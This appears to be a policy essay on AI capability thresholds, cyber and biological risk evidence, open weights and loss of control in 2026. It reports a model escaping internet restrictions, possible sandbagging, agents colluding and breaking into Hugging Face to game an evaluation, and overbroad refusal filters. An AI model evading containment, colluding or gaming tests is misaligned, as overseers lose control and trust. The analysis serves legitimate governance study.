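GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main new model of 2026, was the first real test of the Critical threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on the model until it met stricter security controls. Eleven days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, that work was still on hold, and so was the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

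OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, the model could discover and exploit new flaws in many well-defended systems without a human directing every stage. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and released the model with restrictions that month.

The threshold clearly led OpenAI to interrupt development as well as release, and OpenAI acted before it was certain that Astra had crossed it. No outsider found the problem first, whereas Amazon had done so with Fable 5. This is good evidence that a company can commit in advance to an expensive response and then carry out at least part of it.

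It is harder to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. The promise lasted only until OpenAI specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and the company could say that its August controls met that standard. The 2025 framework contained no such standard for outsiders to check the controls against. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework in August, as its models approached or crossed the existing thresholds. Because the company chose the threshold, judged when Astra had reached it, and decided which safeguards were good enough, its own claim to have complied would be weak evidence that it had.

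OpenAI treated the "Critical" ability as acceptable with sufficient safeguards rather than forbidden, and two months later it sold a specialised model at the same level to selected customers. This approach resembles the EU's rule on image models, except that no public authority decided whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI's later stops were prompted by its models' propensities, or how they tend to behave, rather than by capability thresholds. On 20 September, a model in training got past restrictions on its internet access, and the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI also held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model behaved. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, now sets out protections for every stage from research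 to public release.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy once included a clearer commitment to pause if the company's safeguards were not adequate for a model's abilities, whatever its commercial plans. The company removed that commitment in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the policy, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, describes safety as "a collective action problem" in which the overall risk depends on several developers.

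A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops and the others continue, the most capable models will come from less careful companies, and the public may end up less safe. If a company expects to break its promise for this reason, it is better to withdraw the promise openly. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. Anterola and colleagues make the related point that when one company weakens its thresholds, the others come under pressure to do the same. Common minimum thresholds would relieve that pressure if a public body enforced them, but no such body exists.

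In August and September, OpenAI paused important work for weeks and still released its model. This is some evidence against the view that no company can realistically stop alone. But the pause was short and there was an obvious way to end it, so it is little evidence of whether a company would stop for a year while its competitors sold something better.

A company can also loosen a threshold without withdrawing any promise, by changing how it interprets the wording. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that, taking the CB-2 language "at face value", Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to people working on novel weapons. It still concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because this literal reading didn't match the risks the policy was meant to address, and it expected to revise the wording. Anthropic may be right about the risks, but a court could not enforce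 a prohibition if the developer decided what the limit meant after testing the model.

### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues published a method in July 2026 that would replace phrases such as "significant help" with a number. For each kind of attack, they calculate the expected harm in a year:

E[H] = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the total harm with the model minus the total harm without it, summed over all kinds of attack. The researchers then multiply this difference by an exposure factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is far below 1 if only vetted customers have access, 1 for ordinary public access, and 2 for published weights, which users can copy and strip of safeguards.

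For cyberattacks, the researchers start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack and estimate how a model as capable as Mythos Preview would change each one. Most of the inputs are their own assumptions, but the success rate for attacks on large companies comes from a simulated 32-step attack that Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts.

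The researchers illustrate the calculation with ransomware attacks on large companies. They assume that without AI there are 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, so the annual harm is $100 billion. They also assume that public access to the model would increase attempts by 10 per cent, or 5,000, and that 60 per cent of these would succeed, resulting in 3,000 more successful attacks and $12 billion of extra harm. If only vetted customers had access, the exposure factor for this kind of attack would be 0.009, reducing the extra harm to $108 million.

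Over all ten kinds of attack, public access adds $67.9 billion a year. Filters on the public service reduce this to $39.3 billion, and limiting access to vetted customers reduces it to about $320 million. The researchers compare these totals with a reference level of $1 billion, taken from SB 53. To get below that level, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows. By this measure, the same capability is unacceptable if sold to the public but possibly acceptable if limited to vetted customers, which was also Anthropic's position on Mythos Preview.

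The numbers are too weak to support a prohibition, as the researchers largely accept. Their other estimate of the success rate for attacks on large companies, which they built up stage by stage, is 8.4 per cent instead of 60, and using it would reduce the example's $12 billion to $1.7 billion. The example could also be too low, because it counts only the extra attempts. If the model raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from 50 to 60 per cent as well, that would add another $20 billion. The calculation ignores defenders' use of AI, and it compares a worldwide annual total with a figure that SB 53 applies to a single incident.

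A more basic problem is that most of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other common crimes. The researchers calculate that a model unable to complete the simulated attack even once would still add $49.9 billion, about fifty times the $1 billion limit. Much weaker models would therefore also exceed the limit, so it gives no reason to draw the line at Mythos Preview's level of skill.

The researchers propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model's rate of completing the simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, given a fixed computing budget and number of trials. This threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the rate to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so the precaution doesn't work.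 Requiring the lower end to exceed, say, 5 per cent would fix this, but they would have to justify that figure.

The method doesn't yet produce a number for biology, because sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare for anyone to check estimates of N, P or h against experience. The researchers present this as a finding about which evidence is missing.

Proposals from Berkeley start instead with a level of risk that society should refuse to tolerate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as unacceptable however well people manage them. The paper also describes a method, developed by Jackson and others, that represents attackers, AI capabilities and defences as a network of linked probabilities. The method estimates whether a threat crosses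 a limit chosen in advance. Crossing that limit could trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit.

This method has the advantage of accounting for defences. It also makes a threshold more like a prohibition, because a company could not excuse an intolerable risk by pointing to its profits or its rivals. But someone still has to choose the limit, and the estimates depend on the same scarce data. The best argument for setting a rough limit anyway is that a mass killing is irreversible, while a government can loosen a limit that proves too strict.

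### Whether anyone can measure a threshold

The frameworks are often too vague to test. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most used phrases like "may consider", which left them discretion over major steps such as a pause.

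These scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do, and some of the researchers had helped write the standard they applied. The comparison between companies is more persuasive. A framework that combined the best commitments of all twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores don't simply reflect an impossible standard.

Tests can miss abilities that a model has. Anterola and colleagues report that models did up to 59 per cent better on the simulated network attack when testers let them process 100 million tokens (small units of text) instead of 10 million, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt at the lower limit might succeed at a higher one, which a rich attacker could afford. A threshold that doesn't specify a token limit therefore lets a developer pass by testing with a low one. Small numbers of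 trials also make results uncertain. If a model succeeds in two of ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and perform differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than its predecessor in a trial involving biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues suggest that it might have recognised the trial, though chance could also explain the result. OpenAI calls deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", and responds by finding a way to test that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

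Developers have mostly dealt with such doubts by treating a model as if it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology without definitive evidence, and Anthropic did the same with its CB-1 threshold. This works well when crossing a threshold means adding safeguards, because a false alarm only costs some money and annoys some users. It works less well for a prohibition, because a government that bans models on doubt alone will ban many harmless ones. Requiring proof instead means developers can avoid a ban by testing badly.

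Even a perfect test of a model's capabilities would leave the danger uncertain. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because the harm also depends on attackers and on how well their targets defend themselves. They consider benchmarks useful mainly for showing that a capability exists. Such evidence is enough to justify examining a model more closely, but not to ban it.

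Outside testers could at least make it harder for a company to skimp on testing or interpret its results generously. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group recommends which safeguards a model needs, company leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

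## Help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks

The AI capabilities that people most often propose to prohibit are help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks. Both are normally dangerous only when somebody wants to do harm, so the case for a ban depends on how much a model would help such people and how much everyone else would lose from the ban. The evidence from 2026 is much better on cyberattacks than on biological weapons, although biological weapons could cause worse disasters.

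### Three kinds of help in biology

A model could guide a novice through making a known agent, speed up the work of trained scientists, or help design an agent that doesn't exist yet. All three overlap with legitimate work. A student who wants to keep cells alive in a dish needs the same detailed instructions as a novice attacker. Vaccine researchers also want to read the literature and plan experiments faster. Gene therapy companies modify harmless viruses to carry DNA into patients' cells, and predicting how a modified virus will behave is also an early step towards designing a dangerous one.

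By contrast, very few people have a lawful reason to make a pathogen that could start a pandemic, and most of them presumably work in specialised laboratories with experts nearby. Forbidding help with that task would therefore do little harm. But the task consists largely of ordinary laboratory work, and a regulator that forbade help with laboratory work in general would hinder a great deal of legitimate research.

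### A trial with 153 novices

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using only the tools they already have. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public measurement of uplift for novices. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. Participants worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence.

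The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models had no safety classifiers. The people who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

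Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the data from all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have somewhat reduced novices' chance of success or more than doubled it, though the researchers put the probability of some benefit at about 85 per cent. They had not originally planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight.

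The trial was too small to reliably detect a benefit from AI. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the completion rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to make a virus within two months, but weak evidence that the models gave no help.

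The trial also differed from a real attack in important ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. On the other hand, an attacker might have more than eight weeks, more skill with AI and a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

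How the participants used the models may explain some of the disappointing results. The models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice would have trouble noticing these errors. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show what careful technique and healthy cells look like. These findings are a reason to be cautious about written tests, on which models had already outperformed experts.

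### Anthropic's findings on CB-1 and CB-2

Newer evidence about help with biological weapons comes mostly from developers' own tests, in which people write plans but don't carry them out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, treats the model as having reached CB-1, the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons. Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 5 in July and for Mythos 5.1 in September. It judged the uplift from a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to be limited. The CB-1 classifications are precautionary, and Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model has passed the threshold.

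Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons, used to apply to a model that could significantly help a moderately funded team with expert backing. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a later version applies to a model that could take the place of world-leading specialists throughout a project. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording affects whether a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That sounds like significant help, so the model would arguably have crossed the old threshold, though it does not cross the new one if the team still needs its specialist.

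The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three generalist teams produced better plans than every specialist team. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

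Anthropic took the generalists' finish in the top two places as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But all six teams had the model, so the exercise could not measure how large that advantage would have been without it. If the six teams had finished in random order, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. The two exercises suggest that a good generalist with a strong model can write a plan close to a specialist's, though they do not show that either plan would work.

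Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, while calling it "near the border". The model was good at combining published knowledge but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It continued with plans after identifying flaws in them, and its optimistic estimates often failed under expert questioning. When non-specialist teams used it to plan a hypothetical biological attack, every plan had critical gaps. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reported much the same weaknesses. No expert in the weapons tests rated Mythos 5.1's help as equal to a world-leading specialist's, and one chemist gave it the lowest possible score.

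These are sensible reasons, but they depend on a small number of people chosen by the company that wants to release the model. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, urges Anthropic to run larger human tests and to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, and calls for independent risk assessments. Larger tests seem especially important because with five or six teams, one unusually good biologist can change the conclusion.

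Although Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, it added filters to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, to block advanced biological research. In Anthropic's own apps, a question that triggers a filter goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while programmers who connect to the model directly get a refusal by default. The filters also affect harmless questions. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to the weaker model. Anthropic lets vetted life scientists use the model with fewer restrictions, which helps an established laboratory more than a student working alone.

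### Attacks on a simulated company

Testers can measure hacking ability more directly than biological ability, because they can let a model attack a real computer network built for the purpose. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

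The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in the April 2026 test. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of separate expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

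A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. With only ten attempts each time, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be chance. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing because no model had completed that simulation before.

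Progress has also been faster than AISI expected. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then well exceeded that trend. AISI does not know whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

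The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. AISI gave the model network access and told it to attack, nobody defended the networks, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks, a stronger claim than AISI made.

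AISI's simulation had no defenders, which greatly affects how its success rate should be interpreted. If each attempt independently has a 30 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But in a company with a good security team, the first failed attempt might set off an alarm and make the next nine much harder. A small clinic with nobody watching its network may be closer to the simulation.

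These tests leave much less for the human attacker to do than the biology trial did. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had to turn advice into careful physical work, whereas Mythos Preview carried out the attack itself once somebody had given it a target and access.

### Giving defenders a head start

Defenders use the same ability in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected organisations that look after important software. According to Global News' *Anthropic says new Claude Mythos AI is too risky for public use* (2026), the terms of access restrict these organisations to cybersecurity work.

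Some observers doubted that Anthropic should make such decisions, or that holding back the model would achieve much. Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, told Global News that the decision exposed a gap in governance, because companies were deciding for themselves what was dangerous. Daniel Escott, who runs Formic AI, predicted that if Anthropic would not sell such a model, somebody else would. GPT-5.5's results soon gave his prediction some support.

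But even a short delay can be valuable, because a flaw that a defender patches in May is no use to an attacker who gets the same model in September. The benefit depends on how many of the reported flaws defenders patch before rivals catch up. If most are still open by then, the head start has mainly helped defenders identify them.

### Dividing one capability into four kinds of request

When Fable 5 returned to the public in July, after the government lifted its order against the model, Anthropic published a list of the cyber requests it wanted to block. The list has four categories:

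- **Prohibited use** includes making ransomware or other malicious software, sabotaging power or water systems, and stealing data.
- **High-risk dual use** includes breaking into systems to test their security, writing exploits, and finding flaws that other widely available models would miss.
- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that existing tools can already find.
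- **Benign use** includes debugging, installing patches and analysing malicious software.

Anthropic's filters should block the first two categories and allow the last. They should also allow much of the low-risk category, but Anthropic admits that they block "a large fraction" of it. The company deliberately sets the filters to block anything that isn't clearly safe, and calls the acceptable requests they block a "safety margin". It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin also includes some benign requests, so a programmer who asks for help with an ordinary bug may get an answer from a weaker model or none at all.

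Anthropic concedes that its "prohibited use" category includes things defenders regularly do for lawful reasons, such as evading security software to check whether it works. The company weighs risks against benefits for each type of request, and it prohibits these types because attackers gain far more from the model's help than defenders do.

Whether work in the high-risk category is legitimate depends on purpose and permission. Anthropic says the difference between a legitimate security test and a crime is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The text of a request often shows neither, and the model can't reliably determine whether the user has permission. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. For Fable 5, the company chose to block the whole category until it had better ways to identify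 trustworthy users.

Finding flaws can fall into either dual-use category, depending on what rival models can do. Anthropic would block a request to find a kind of flaw that only Fable 5 could find, but if many public models could find it, Anthropic would prefer to let Fable 5 find it and help fix it. The classification can therefore change even if the model and the request stay the same.

The policy changed quickly. In September, five months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a stronger model, Fable 5.1, which it says lets anyone look for flaws in source code. The company continued to block high-risk requests such as writing exploits. Fable 5.1 made fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 did at launch, though it still blocked more than Opus 5 did.

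Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1 to run Claude Security, a product that scans a business customer's code and suggests patches for a person to review. Customers get the model's defensive results without general access to its other cyber skills. An attacker with stolen code could still learn something from the suggested patches, but the product seems safer than an unrestricted model.

### Grading a bypass

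The four categories work only if people cannot easily bypass the filters, so the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that Anthropic drafted after the June order matters too. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up the scores on the draft's four criteria, which include how much the bypass helps an attacker and how easily others could find it. They may raise the resulting level but not lower it.

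A bypass that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools is automatically rated CJS-0. The company's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same bypass would be CJS-0 today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The rule is a reasonable way to decide how urgently to repair a filter. As a measure of danger, it has the usual weakness of marginal risk, because a bypass can look harmless when rivals' filters are weak.

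Adding the scores could also give a widely known trick that helps a little the same total as a secret method that gives expert help, although the secret method might do far more damage if a hostile government found it. Anthropic lets assessors raise a score, which reduces this problem but brings back the discretion that a common scale was supposed to limit. The scale is an early draft, and Anthropic has asked for criticism.

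### Both capabilities under the three legal tests

Neither capability fails the no-lawful-use test. Security firms write exploits for clients, and scientists need almost every laboratory skill that a weapon maker would need. Help with making a pandemic pathogen comes closest to failing, because so few people could use it lawfully. It would probably fail a test that disregarded very small lawful uses, as the chemical treaty's rule on weapons factories does.

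A purpose test would apply to the attacker but not the developer, as with other misuse of general models. Vetting programmes, such as those Anthropic runs for life scientists and security workers, apply a purpose test to customers in advance. They probably work best for people with an employer and a record of similar work, and they can fail if a vetted person turns hostile or someone steals their account.

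The risk-benefit test gives the most useful answers, but in biology the figures are mostly guesses. Suppose that without AI there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that amateurs cause an outbreak that kills 10 million people, which makes 10,000 expected deaths a year. A model that multiplied the chance by 1.42, the central estimate in Hong and colleagues' trial, would add 4,200 expected deaths a year. At the low end of the trial's interval, the model would prevent 2,600, and at the high end it would add 16,200. If the initial chance were 1 in 100,000, the central estimate would add only 42. Nobody has shown that a ratio for single laboratory tasks applies to a whole attack.

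This uncertainty hardly matters for help with making a pandemic pathogen, because the public gains almost nothing from such help and even 42 expected deaths a year would justify withholding it. It matters a great deal for general laboratory help, because faster medical research could easily save more than 42 lives a year but might not save 4,200. The case for prohibiting answers that help someone make a pandemic pathogen is therefore much stronger than the case for prohibiting the general laboratory ability that makes those answers possible, which is weak.

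Whether an AI capability is unsafe depends more on who has access to it for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, as the restricted release of Mythos Preview showed. When the general public has access, filters that let a model find software flaws but not write exploits keep much of the benefit, though a skilled attacker can sometimes build an exploit from a description of a flaw.

### Whether biology is different

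The usual argument for treating biological weapons more strictly than cyberattacks is that an outbreak could kill millions of people and nobody could undo it. A software company can copy a patch to a million computers overnight, while a vaccine takes much longer to develop and make, and then millions of people have to receive it. Knowing how to attack also helps defenders less in biology. Finding a software flaw is part of the work of fixing it, but knowing how to make a virus is only a small part of knowing how to stop one.

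One reply is that this makes cyber defence sound easier than it is. Many owners install patches late or never, and some machines in hospitals and factories are hard to update. Most cyberattacks do damage that money and time can repair, but an attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill people.

Another reply is that physical work makes biological attacks harder. An attacker needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and the authorities might notice the effort to get them. Most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' study failed even with a laboratory ready for them. A cyberattack can run from a laptop against thousands of targets at once. Cybercrime is also common today, whereas sophisticated biological attacks have been very rare, so a small increase in cyber skill might do more harm in an ordinary year than a similar increase in biological skill.

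It is also uncertain how many people would try. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the threats remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable tools to sophisticated ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effects on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. However, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-assisted attack as a credible concern.

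The history of terrorism is useful evidence about ordinary groups, but it is weaker evidence about what happens if a difficult weapon becomes easier to make. Terrorists may have preferred guns and bombs partly because biological weapons were unreliable. If an AI model made biological weapons more reliable, terrorists' past choices would be a poorer guide to their future ones. One group with unusual aims would still be enough to cause a pandemic.

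On balance, the argument from irreversible harm is convincing for contagious biological agents. It is weaker for toxins and non-contagious diseases, whose damage would be closer to that of a large bomb or chemical release. Contagious agents justify blocking help before anyone has proved that a model gives much uplift, because waiting for proof could mean waiting for an outbreak. Most cyber skills justify a temporary restriction that gives defenders time to find and repair flaws. Automated attacks on power, water and medical equipment deserve stricter treatment because they can kill people before the flaws are patched.

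Anthropic's decisions in 2026 roughly fit this distinction. By September it had begun letting the public use its models to find flaws in source code, but it kept the expanded biology filters it had introduced in June. Commercial interests may also have influenced these decisions, since many more of its customers write software than work with viruses.

### When anyone can download the weights

Almost all of these conclusions assume that the developer keeps control of the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, and users can get past its built-in safeguards by training it further or jailbreaking it. Filters that run on the developer's computers don't come with a downloaded model, and the developer can't check who is using it.

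Anthropic considers the remaining risk of releasing CB-1 models low because it filters requests, controls exemptions, responds quickly to jailbreaks and protects the weights from theft. That argument would not work for published weights. A company that published a model with the same ability would have to show that the ability itself was not dangerous enough to matter. Hong and colleagues' trial gives some support to that claim for mid-2025 models, since it tested them without safety classifiers and found at most a modest benefit. It gives no support for the claim about a model as strong as Mythos 5.

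There are good reasons to publish weights when the danger is low. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending confidential data to anyone, and a scientist whom no American vetting programme would recognise can use it freely. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness and would base each model's tier on a rigorous risk assessment. This seems better than a single rule for every model, though the assessment has to be right the first time, because nobody can tighten access once the weights are published.

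A developer could reduce the damage from a model that can help with cyberattacks by giving it to defenders first and publishing it a year later, after they had patched most of the flaws it could find. Badly maintained systems would still be exposed, and users could train the published model to write exploits again. Delaying release would not protect people from biological weapons in the same way, because people do not become immune to every possible agent while the developer waits. Better vaccines and faster detection of outbreaks would help, but no one knows when they will be available.

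A government could reasonably prohibit publishing the weights of any model that would give novices substantial help with contagious weapons, however good the developer's reasons. This is the clearest case, for either biological weapons or cyberattacks, for a rule that ignores the deployer's intent, although it would forbid only one way of releasing the model and the developer could still keep it. The rule would need enough international support to stop developers in other countries from publishing equally capable models.

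Keeping the weights private does not fully solve the problem. In June, Anthropic estimated that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think states were making this a priority. But if a developer cannot protect a much more dangerous model from theft, the argument against publishing that model is also an argument against training it.

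## Capabilities that can do harm without a malicious user

Vetting customers keeps a dangerous model away from people who mean harm, but it doesn't help when the model does something nobody asked for. Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to close old staff accounts. If the agent breaks into a supplier's computers because that is the quickest way to finish, the supplier is harmed even though the hospital meant well. An agent that copied itself to other machines, or prevented people from switching it off, would be dangerous in the same way. A related worry is that automated AI research could move faster than people can check it, even if every system follows its instructions.

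### Degrees of losing control

People use "loss of control" for anything from a misbehaving program to human extinction. In a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the term covers any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. The Singapore Consensus uses it only for cases where people have no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues sort possible events by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be stopped only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

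The boundaries are rough, and the researchers drew them from only twelve scenarios in earlier writing. The distinction still matters when deciding what to prohibit, because a developer can respond to a deviation by repairing its test environment or retraining the model. Only the two worse degrees could therefore justify banning a system that most people would use without trouble.

### The analogy with a contagious weapon

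Weapons law offers a precedent. It prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can limit, which is one way a weapon can be indiscriminate by nature. The equivalent argument for AI has three premises.

1. If people cannot keep a thing's effects within acceptable limits, and those effects could be catastrophic, nobody should use it, however good their reasons.
2. An AI system with certain abilities could exceed its authority, copy itself or resist shutdown, and its effects would then spread beyond any limit its deployer had set.
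3. Neither training nor containment can reliably prevent this.

Therefore nobody should deploy an AI system with those abilities.

Premise 1 is sound for contagious diseases. The law of war doesn't govern a company's software, but the reason for the rule still applies, because neither a deployer nor a commander can prevent harm by being careful once they can't control the effects. The premise does need the word "catastrophic", because people accept some smaller harms that nobody can limit, such as pet cats killing birds.

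The analogy is weakest at premise 2. A contagious virus spreads whenever it meets a suitable host, so its ability to spread and its tendency to spread are practically the same. An AI system that can copy itself may never do so. Self-replication also relies mostly on ordinary skills. System administrators move large files, rent computers and keep programs running after a fault, so a model that helps them well could probably do much of what self-replication requires. For harm to occur, the system must have the ability, try to use it unasked, and find a gap in its containment, and the word "could" in premise 2 covers only the first of these conditions.

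An invented example shows how these factors combine. A company's agents carry out a million tasks a year, and in one task in 10,000 an agent tries to exceed its authority. Half of these attempts are skilled enough to be dangerous, and the company's containment fails against one skilled attempt in 100. The expected number of escapes is 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 × 1/100 = 0.5 a year, or one every two years. If the agents made such attempts a hundred times less often, the company could expect one escape every 200 years. Containment that failed a hundred times less often would have the same effect. Removing the ability that makes the attempts dangerous would reduce the number to zero, but the company would lose the useful work that depended on that ability.

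This seems to favour better behaviour and better containment over a ban. But the factors are not independent. A more capable agent will find more gaps, so containment will fail more often. Its behaviour is also harder to measure if it can recognise tests, so the figure of one in 10,000 may be only a guess. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes a researcher who thinks that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, greater capability undermines both alternatives to limiting it, and the objection to premise 2 does not defeat the argument.

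Most of the disagreement is therefore about premise 3. Stix and colleagues think that developers who solved the problem of misaligned goals would still face occasional "pure malfunctions", so some containment will always be necessary. They recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires. The hospital's agent, for example, needs the staff directory but not access to a supplier's network. This advice works well for narrow jobs but is harder to follow for an agent that writes software or does research, because such work requires the internet, powerful computers and permission to run new code. Stix and colleagues also expect commercial and strategic pressure to give agents wider permissions over time.

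### What agents did in 2026

The largest incident of the year happened in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation would score them, rather than steal the answers.

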